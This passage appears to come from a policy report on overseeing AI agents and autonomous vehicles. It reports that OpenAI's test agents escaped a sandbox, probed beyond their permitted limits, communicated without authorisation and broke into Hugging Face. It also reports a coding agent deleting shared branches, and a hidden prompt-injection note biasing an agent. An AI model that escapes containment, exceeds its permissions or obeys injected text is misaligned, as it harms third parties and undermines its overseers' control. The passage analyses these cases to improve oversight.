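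The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suits these cases better. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, they submit a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. It is less clear whether the code applies to the prototype, since the Act's duties concern models that companies put on the European market, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

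These deadlines all start when the developer learns of the incident. If they had applied to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would have easily met them all by going public on 21 July, one day after making the connection. None would have shortened the nine days before that, or addressed the decision of 27 June. A developer that monitors its agents poorly gets more time, because it learns of incidents later. Regulators could counter this by also requiring developers to report how long each incident went unnoticed.

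Criminal law is poorly suited to this kind of incident. Schneier asks why the United States has not charged OpenAI under its Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the attack on Hugging Face to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. The damage is comparable, but the legal comparison is weaker because the law depends on whether access was intentional. Robert Morris released his worm on purpose, while nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the agents to leave the sandbox. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as strongly believing that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

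### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to present a safety case before they can continue a large training run, well before the model's release.

The July tests show how a safety case might help. It would have included the claims that the agents could not reach the internet and that staff would notice and stop them if they did. By the end of June, OpenAI had evidence against both claims. With the claims in writing, the on-call staff could have checked the alert against them and seen that the argument for running the test had failed, without having to work out how dangerous a message board was.

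The safety case would also need regular checks, because training changes the model. OpenAI found that agents tried more often to probe their surroundings beyond permitted limits over one of the runs that produced the prototype. Serious unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply. A safety case that was sound when the run began could have gone out of date halfway through, as the argument at Moerdijk did.

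Two weaknesses remain. First, a rule limited to training runs would not have covered ExploitGym, which was a test, although the prototype learned some of its behaviors in training. Second, developers would write the safety cases for their own runs when stopping is expensive, and the Nimrod assurance work went wrong under similar pressure. An outside reviewer would need access to the alerts as well as the developer's argument, and the power to keep a run stopped.

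### Would better procedure have been enough?

One explanation of these cases is that the companies ran their tests badly. OpenAI left its reasoning monitors off, gave agents tasks that may have been impossible, and restarted after an incident it had not understood. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* points out that the main security lessons are old ones, such as isolating whatever runs code and watching login credentials closely. The dates also support this explanation, since OpenAI had about six weeks between the first warning and the break-in, much longer than a person needs to stop a test.

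People may no longer be able to keep up with the agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Hugging Face counted 7,677 actions by the agents on 11 July, or about one every 11 seconds. Under OpenAI's new rule, an alert could take an hour to produce a pause, during which agents working at that rate would take about 320 more actions. Most of the agents' actions failed, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), but an attacker that makes thousands of attempts needs only a few to succeed.

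A response within an hour would have been fast enough in the July attack on Hugging Face, because the agents reached the internet three days before they broke in. It would have been too slow on 19 July, when agents already inside OpenAI's systems read the 956 secrets within three hours of the first alert. People can manage the slow early stage of such an attack if they recognise it, but an automatic system has to stop the agents once they have broken in.

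Recognizing the danger was the harder problem, and speed was only part of the reason. The responders on 27 June found the message board but did not see where it could lead. Bainbridge's objection to such monitoring applies here, since a message board between software agents may have looked odd but harmless. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that models are now capable in so many ways that people can lose track of how good they are at any one of them. Overseers also depend on AI to understand what happened. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours rather than days, after Anthropic's models had refused much of the work because it looked like hacking.

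Failures of procedure therefore explain most of what went wrong in July, and the case for a lasting gap depends more on future incidents. One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. That is a personal judgement, and the September incident counts slightly against it, since it was another warning and involved no comparable break-in. Clearer evidence of a lasting gap would be an incident in which the agents did serious damage even though the monitors were running, the alert reached someone promptly, and that person followed the rules.

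OpenAI's stated goal is a system that stops severe incidents without human involvement. False alarms would make such a system expensive. OpenAI's coding agents alone set off roughly seven moderately serious alerts a day, and if even a few such alerts stopped a large training run, staff would be under pressure to make the system less sensitive. People would still have to decide what triggers a shutdown and when to restart, but they would not need to make either decision at machine speed. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had taken over a shared service, and could have spent longer finding out why it happened.

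## Users who approve an AI agent's actions

Most people who oversee an AI agent don't have the security tools and on-call colleagues that OpenAI's responders had. They have only a request for approval on their screen. For example, a coding agent asks the programmer for permission before some steps of a task.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

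An approval prompt stops the agent just before it runs such a command and shows the command to the user, who allows or refuses it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The prompt helps only if the user notices that this command affects the shared server.

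Users can also approve actions in advance. A narrow rule might let the agent run a program that formats code. A rule that lets it run any Python code permits almost everything, because the agent can write the code itself. Claude Code also has a setting that skips all approval prompts.

A user who has approved everything can still interrupt the agent. Interrupting works well when a long task is heading in the wrong direction, but a delete command may finish before anyone has read it. After that, the user can only try to undo the change. Version control, which stores earlier versions of the code, makes most edits easy to reverse. The user can recover a deleted branch only if a copy survives, and a password the agent has posted in public stays compromised even if the user removes the post.

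### What users do in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest field study of these choices. It draws on nearly a million individual tool calls, such as running a command or sending a message, by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. It also covers Claude Code sessions, which the company could follow from start to finish, with samples of about 500,000 sessions for some questions. For privacy reasons, researchers had Claude, Anthropic's model, classify the sessions instead of reading them.

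People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder reads the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Even at a 9% interruption rate, more than nine turns in ten run uninterrupted. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interruptions therefore show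 that users are paying some attention, but not that they would catch a dangerous command.

The median turn of unattended work lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

Claude Code also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In about a third of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval or confirmation before an action. Such stops are useful when an agent detects its own uncertainty, which the agent that deleted the branches apparently failed to do.

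Users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic first reported an approval rate of 93%. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a rate of 97% and reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off.

Users who approve 97% of requests may still be reading them. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they review plans more carefully. However, a programmer can reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of judgement.

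The logs can't settle the matter because they record a click but not whether the user read or understood the command. They also miss checks outside the tool, such as a colleague reviewing the code the next day. The comparison between new and experienced users covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been readier to trust the agent from the start. All the data come from one company's models, used mostly for programming, in a product whose default settings encouraged new users to approve actions manually.

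For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely the practitioners checked an agent depended on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. The researchers warn toolmakers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

This approval fatigue also appears in accident reports. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. It attributes 80 of these to automatic approval and 31 to prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files, with some reports in both groups. These reports show two ways approval can fail, but they can't show how often agents damage files.

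### What reviewers catch in experiments

Experimenters can plant a bad request and see whether people refuse it. In the largest such test, Anthropic had an outside vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

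Other experiments found much higher rates. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who decided whether to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven actions.

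The difference may be partly due to how often the actions were wrong. About one in three actions shown to Yan's participants was excessive, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to real use. Neither group had much to lose, since the testers were not working on their own code and Yan's assistant did not use real accounts. People might be more careful with their own files, but they would also be busier and have seen many more prompts.

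**Better explanations** help, but they have a drawback. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that look harmless without their history. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a conventional approval prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

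Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests, using one of four displays. With a conventional prompt, they approved 55% of the unsafe requests. With a full log of earlier steps and the user's original instructions, they approved 32.5%. The fourth display contained the same facts as the log but added a sentence connecting them, in this case that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. With that display, they approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests.

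Most of that improvement came from giving people more information. Whether the connecting sentence helped further is uncertain. It was associated with an adjusted improvement of 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. Median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds, reported workload rose by more than half, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%.

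A clearer display can also mislead users. In the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors in lists of an agent's steps. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong, perhaps because it put prominent green ticks beside requirements that had been wrongly confirmed. The green lights before the Orlando drone show also falsely reassured the pilot.

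**Warnings** can also fail to protect users. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues gave 303 people realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had secretly compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a job application biased the agent's choice of candidate. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack. Security warnings often increased trust in the agent, and the effective ones interrupted the work and made checking easy. Technical experts were sometimes easier to deceive because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output.

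People are much better at finding an agent's mistake when it causes a visible failure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants completed Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily found the defect when it made the automatic checks fail, but when the checks passed, they often missed it and remained highly confident. Time pressure may also lead people to check less, but the evidence is weaker. In the team's earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, some said they checked less when rushed.

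### A second model as the reviewer

Anthropic used its experiment to justify replacing most approval prompts with a second AI model, called a classifier, that reviews actions before they run. It made this "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. After the classifier refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user to decide.

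The classifier blocked 89% of the commands shown to the 1,053 testers. Keeping the human as a second check would have added very little, since the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. They caught about 15% of the commands it blocked, so the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same ones.

The classifier did less well on real mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. When it missed an action, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The company was also testing its own product against a human baseline it chose, so an independent repeat with programmers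 working on their own projects would be valuable.

### One harmful action in a thousand

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a reviewer catches half of the harmful ones they see. The calculation assumes that this rate stays constant, that a refused action does not return in another form, and that every action the reviewer doesn't see goes ahead. It also counts all harmful actions as equally bad and leaves out harmless actions refused by mistake.

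A reviewer who sees every action lets through 50 of the 100 harmful ones. If software shows the reviewer only the tenth it rates riskiest, the number that get through depends on how many of the 100 are in that tenth.

| What the reviewer sees | Requests shown | Harmful ones shown | Caught | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| A tenth containing every harmful action | 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
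| A tenth containing 80% of them | 10,000 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| A tenth chosen at random | 10,000 | 10 | 5 | 95 |

In general, out of 100 harmful actions, the number that get through is 100 × (1 − *s* × *c*), where *s* is the share of harmful actions that the software shows and *c* is the share of those that the reviewer catches. If *c* stays fixed, selective review can catch at most as many harmful actions as full review, but it saves time. At the median speeds in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, 100,000 conventional prompts would take about 450 hours, while 10,000 prompts with the fuller explanation would take about 92 hours.

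Selective review prevents more harm only if seeing fewer requests makes the reviewer more alert. A reviewer who sees 80% of the harmful actions must catch more than 62.5% of them to stop more than a reviewer who sees them all and catches 50%. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers suggests that fewer prompts could help, but Yan found no such benefit. In one of her groups, a model let eight routine actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the user. These users blocked 53.9%, slightly less than those who saw all 18. A session of 18 prompts may be too short to tire anyone.

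### Accountability or habit

The argument for having users approve each action is that someone should be accountable for what an agent does, and the agent can't be. A prompt lets a person decide before the harm occurs and leaves a record of who allowed the action. European law also requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Yan's results give this position some support, since approving each action blocked more than rules users wrote in advance, by about 20 percentage points.

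But the reason those rules performed badly weakens the argument. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved most of the requests. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133. An investigator would find a record of consent for nearly all of them, even though the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants also reported feeling highly in control whichever system they used.

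Users have little accountability for approving an action if they could not tell what they were approving. When a programmer approves a command and the prompt didn't show its effect, blaming the programmer does more to protect the toolmaker than to prevent damage to anyone's files. Approving a plan is a better basis for responsibility because the user can compare it with what they wanted, though the agent may still depart from it.

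Anthropic opposes any legal requirement for people to approve every action, arguing that it would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company profits when agents work longer without stopping, but the independent experiments also show that people miss a great deal. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's degree of freedom is partly its designers' choice. Users' habit of clicking "yes" is a poor reason to give an agent more freedom.

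Limits on access are the best replacement for routine prompts because they don't depend on anyone's attention. An agent without credentials for the shared server can't delete branches there. Such limits can fail, as OpenAI's sandboxes did in July, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that the value of automatic approval inside a sandbox depends on how well the sandbox is configured. Users can also prohibit actions outright. In Yan's study, "never" would have blocked every excessive use of private data without blocking any required task, but only 10 of 35 people chose it.

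Many of the remaining prompts are unnecessary if the agent's actions can be undone. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends checkpoints that let developers undo an agent's other actions as well as its code changes. Yan suggests a short countdown before a reversible action, during which the user can cancel it. Neither helps once confidential data have been sent outside the organization.

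A person could manage to review every irreversible action, and this would focus their attention where mistakes do the most harm. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible. At that rate, 100,000 actions would include 800 irreversible ones, and a reviewer could spend half a minute on each in less than seven hours. The 0.8% figure comes from Claude's own classifications, and the software would have to recognise irreversible actions reliably before they ran. Approving every step is hard to justify for ordinary edits, but approval remains worthwhile for irreversible actions and for changes to systems that other people depend on.

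An employer who relies on approvals can also test whether they work, and Anthropic's method is easy to copy. The employer occasionally replaces the text of a prompt with a dangerous command, makes sure that approving it does nothing, and counts how many people refuse. If staff catch only one in seven of these commands, as the paid testers did, the employer needs another safeguard.

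## One supervisor for many drones or cars

A programmer usually approves commands from only one AI agent, but drone operators and robotaxi companies give each supervisor several vehicles, because one supervisor per vehicle would cost about as much as one pilot or driver per vehicle. This works well when the vehicles need help at different times, but in San Francisco in December 2025, a power cut caused the same problem for hundreds of robotaxis on the same evening.

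### What the supervisor can command

An American company that delivers packages by drone needs an air carrier certificate, plus an exemption or waiver to fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), according to the FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)*. The FAA decides for each operation how many drones one pilot may supervise. BVLOS waivers have historically required one pilot per drone, DroneXL (2026) reports, but the FAA has now approved one pilot for four Skydio drones. Skydio already had approvals for the Las Vegas police and the New York Power Authority, so its customers use the drones to respond to incidents and inspect equipment, not to deliver parcels.

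The number of drones per supervisor means little unless the task is also specified. A pilot in Orlando had a waiver for 500 drones, but they all followed one preset plan over a lake, while four police drones might be at four different emergencies. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would also change who supervises, by dividing the work between an operations supervisor and flight coordinators.

In a delivery fleet, software typically flies the route, and the pilot can tell a drone to hold, turn back or land. Software can also keep drones apart, a task that would otherwise take more of the pilot's attention with each drone added. In 2024, the FAA allowed two delivery companies, Zipline and Wing, to share airspace near Dallas because they exchanged flight plans through a traffic management system (FAA, 2024).

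Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses a shared pool of remote assistants instead of assigning particular cars to each one. It described this system in a February 2026 letter to a US senator, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). About 70 assistants are on duty worldwide for a fleet of over 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per assistant. They do not watch the cars continuously. When a car's software is uncertain, it sends a request, and a free assistant with the right training answers, on average within seconds.

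An assistant may check whether the car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software can reject the suggestion, and it usually resolves the problem before anyone responds. Waymo's assistants cannot drive a car remotely, but a specially trained team can move a stopped car forward at about 3 kilometres an hour to get it off a fast road. By February, the team had done so only in training. Tesla's remote staff can drive its cars at up to 16 kilometres an hour, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies.

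All seven companies said their software would ignore dangerous advice. The report casts doubt on this by citing an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. This single case shows that the software can fail to reject dangerous advice, but not how often it does.

### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of vehicles that one person can supervise effectively. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich set out the idea in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). Fan-out depends on neglect time, which is how long a vehicle runs well unattended, and interaction time, which is how long the supervisor must spend on a vehicle when it needs help.

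Suppose a drone runs well for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. While the first drone is flying unattended, the supervisor has nine minutes to spare, enough to help nine other drones for a minute each. Counting the first drone, the supervisor can handle ten:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10

With ten drones, the supervisor is always busy, and the drones have to call one at a time, in a fixed order. A real supervisor also needs time to notice a call and work out what the drone was doing. If this adds one minute of waiting to each interaction, the fan-out drops to 9 ÷ 2 + 1 = 5.5, or about five drones.

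In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell studied how waiting times limit the number of drones one operator can supervise. A drone may wait while the operator gets reoriented, while other drones are ahead of it in a queue, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. Including all three delays cut the predicted number of drones by up to 67% in their simulation, and failure to notice caused most of the delay.

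Queues form even if the supervisor notices every call immediately. Suppose the ten drones call at random, with flights still averaging nine minutes and help averaging one. A standard queueing calculation, which assumes that both times are exponentially distributed, gives an average wait of about two minutes before help begins. The supervisor is still idle about 17% of the time, because calls sometimes bunch together and leave gaps when no drone needs help. With five drones, the average wait is about half a minute.

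The formula also gives the time each vehicle must run without help for one person to supervise a given number. To supervise four drones, a pilot needs each one to run for at least three times as long as it takes to help it. At 43 cars per assistant, Waymo needs each car to run for at least 42 times as long as it takes to help it. If an assistant spent 20 seconds on each request, each car could request help at most about once every 14 minutes. The actual requirement is looser because some of the 3,000 cars are parked or charging at any time.

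Outsiders can't check whether Waymo has enough remote staff. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, none of seven companies, including Waymo, would disclose how often remote staff help their cars. Waymo argues in its letter that the raw number of requests is not material to understanding how well its software drives. This is reasonable, because a cautious car might request help with situations it could have handled alone. But a regulator still needs the number to judge whether staffing is adequate.

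### What happens when people try it

Experiments on supervising several vehicles mostly use simulated military drones. In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (2002), Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had 12 people search for targets with one, two or four drones. Participants controlled the drones manually, approved the software's proposals before it acted, or let it act unless they objected. They performed clearly better when approving each proposal than with either of the other two methods. The software gave some participants advice that was wrong 5% of the time, and having to approve its proposals may have kept them involved enough to notice the errors.

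That result supports keeping a human in the loop for up to four vehicles. It doesn't show that this would work for 40, when every request for approval would wait in a queue.

How well one person can supervise several drones also depends on which tasks the software takes over. In *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Dixon, Wickens and Chang, 2005), 36 licensed pilots flew one and two simulated drones while looking for targets and monitoring the aircraft's systems. Audible alerts improved the monitoring and helped the pilots complete their missions. An autopilot improved navigation and, by freeing the pilots' attention, helped them find targets.

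In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007), 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight to new targets. With 16 missiles, their situation awareness and their performance on three separate measures fell significantly. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance declines once people are busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the supervisor in the example above should have about seven drones, since helping them would take seven minutes in every ten.

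The numbers in these experiments don't transfer directly to delivery drones or robotaxis. Operators had to give missiles new targets, which is harder than confirming that a traffic light is out, and all of the vehicles ran much older software than today's. The 70% limit is more useful because a company can measure how busy its own staff are.

NASA studies many-vehicle operations under the label m:N, in which *m* people share *N* vehicles. Waymo's pool is an example. Sharing makes it less of a problem when requests for help happen to come close together. If each supervisor had a fixed group of ten drones, one drone could wait while another supervisor had nothing to do. But the supervisor who answers has not been following that vehicle and must work out its situation from scratch. Sharing also can't help when a single cause makes all the supervisors busy at once.

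### The San Francisco power cut

If all ten drones call at once and each needs one minute of help, the supervisor helps the first immediately, the second waits a minute, and the last waits nine. The average wait is four and a half minutes. The formula still gives ten, because it uses average times and so gives the same result whether the ten calls are spread over ten minutes or come in the same second.

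On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a backlog of confirmation requests built up.

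A drone can hover harmlessly over a garden while it waits for approval, but a car waiting in an intersection blocks other traffic, including other Waymo cars. A commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that staff may have to free some cars before others can move. That is difficult if the system handles each request separately.

Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger services, that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area in the 11 hours from noon. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the CPUC's definition of needing outside help. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo cautioned that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis,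 but that is evidently the number of stops, not cars.

If all 829 cars had requested help at once and each request had taken a minute, 70 assistants would have needed 12 rounds, and the last cars would have waited 11 minutes. The requests did not all come at once, and many take less than a minute, but the assistants also had to serve other cities, and a car that got its answer could reach another dark signal a block later. The outage therefore made requests coincide and also shortened the neglect time. If neglect time falls from nine minutes to two while interaction time stays at one, fan-out falls from ten to three, even without a queue.

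According to Waymo, the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours, but requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

The city had noticed trouble earlier, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the police, fire and emergency management departments. At 2:20 p.m., the first fire crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car in the way and had to move it to make room for other crews. Emergency dispatchers started calling Waymo's hotline for first responders at about 3 p.m. By 8 p.m. they had made 31 calls lasting two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

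A stalled car stopped an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m., and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At another fire, a car blocked an extra crew even though the city had messaged robotaxi companies to avoid the area. The city identified 42 incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, which prevents new trips but doesn't clear cars that are already stuck.

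Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the company to take its cars off the road. "They complied," he said, as quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The hotline had also failed in June 2025, when, according to SFMTA, dispatchers made five calls without an effective response and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor texted. A direct line to the chief executive is a poor safety control because it works only if the mayor knows about the problem and has time to call.

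Some of Waymo's figures differ from the city's. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, while the city had records of at least four. The city also acknowledges that its staff were recording emergencies rather than studying robotaxis, and that it can't fully separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the blackout. The evidence about the delayed ambulance and the unanswered calls doesn't depend on separating the two.

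### What Waymo changed

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He is right in that the cars did what Waymo had designed them to do, but the rule to stop and ask was part of the software. Like the rule at the English chemical reactor, it looked cautious but applied even when standing still was dangerous.

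Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, so that its staff can react sooner. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer confirmation requests. KQED reports that at a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised for its poor communication and said it had improved its staffing for major incidents. Its representative could not say how many people it had added.

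Fewer confirmations mean less human oversight of each crossing, but in this case that is probably an improvement. The cars had crossed thousands of dark signals, and an assistant with a long queue has little time to examine the next picture. A person's answer can also be wrong, as in the school bus case. Waymo has the data to test whether confirmation makes crossings safer by comparing those with and without it, and publishing the results would help regulators decide which questions still need a person.

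City politicians also worried that half of the assistants work in the Philippines. The median signal delay between a car and an assistant is 250 milliseconds when the assistant is abroad, compared with 150 milliseconds when the assistant is in the United States. The extra delay could matter to someone steering a car remotely, but it made no difference to a car that waited in a queue for two minutes.

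The blackout setting prepares Waymo for another blackout, but an earthquake could block roads with rubble, cut mobile phone networks and present the cars with different problems. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. The next mass stranding had a different cause. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, several robotaxis stalled in heavy traffic and some reportedly ran out of battery power, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*. Tow trucks took hours to reach them through the same traffic.

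SFMTA wants California to require emergency plans that grow with each fleet, and exercises with city agencies to test them. This is better than fixing a ratio of cars to staff. A regulator could ask how long the company would need to respond if half the cars in a city requested help at once, then have it test its answer with simulated requests. The regulator could repeat the test whenever the fleet grew.

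Waymo told the CPUC that the outage raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's current rulemaking should address. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company kept the number of stops confidential at a CPUC conference in January. Waymo released the total three weeks later. The city still wants to know where the cars stopped and for how long. Emergency planners need those details to see, for example, whether cars often block the road outside a fire station.

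### California's powers over driverless cars

California passed AB 1777, a law on driverless cars and emergencies, in 2024, but its main duties did not begin until July 2026. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, adopted the detailed rules in April. The table summarises these rules, based on the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) and *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

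| Power | Who uses it | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Contact line | Emergency crews | Respond to calls within 30 seconds |
| Order to leave an area | Local emergency officials | Direct its cars to leave within two minutes and keep others out |
| Notice of noncompliance | Police officers | Send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority for danger |
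| Operating restriction | The DMV | Obey limits on fleet size, location, speed or weather |

*California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*, from FOX 11 Los Angeles, explains that the cars must also have a two-way voice link so that an officer beside a car can talk to the company's staff.

The 30-second rule addresses the 53-minute call directly, but it doesn't ensure that remote staff can move the car. A deputy fire chief told the March hearing that they sometimes can't move a stalled vehicle, so firefighters have to do it. Waymo and the city agree that companies rely too much on first responders for this, according to the county transport authority, SFCTA.

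In March, the city asked to connect its "avoid the area" messages to Waymo's software, but the company's representative would not commit to it. The order to leave an area makes this compulsory. It should work well for a single burning building. In a citywide emergency, it could add to the problem it is meant to solve, because every car in the area would have to change its route at once, and many might request help. Companies should include such an order in their surge tests.

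Unlike a speeding ticket, a police notice is a report and carries no fine. The officer leaves it in the car, hands it to a company representative or sends it to the company, which must forward it to the DMV. A company that fails to do so can lose its permit. Relying on companies to pass on complaints about themselves is a weakness, but the police could easily keep copies and compare them with the DMV's records.

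The clearest known use of these powers came on 17 November 2026, when the DMV banned Waymo from California's freeways, calling its cars there an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo linked the stoppage to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways*). It then stopped freeway driving throughout the United States, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The ban fits the DMV's power to restrict where a company operates, and it left the rest of Waymo's service running.

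It is less clear how much police and emergency crews have used theirs. San Francisco kept robotaxis out of part of its northern waterfront during Fleet Week in October 2026, but the city cited congestion and pedestrian safety at a planned event, so this may have been a separate arrangement rather than an emergency order. It is also unclear how many notices the police have issued since July. The DMV should be able to count them and could publish the total with the emergency line's response times.

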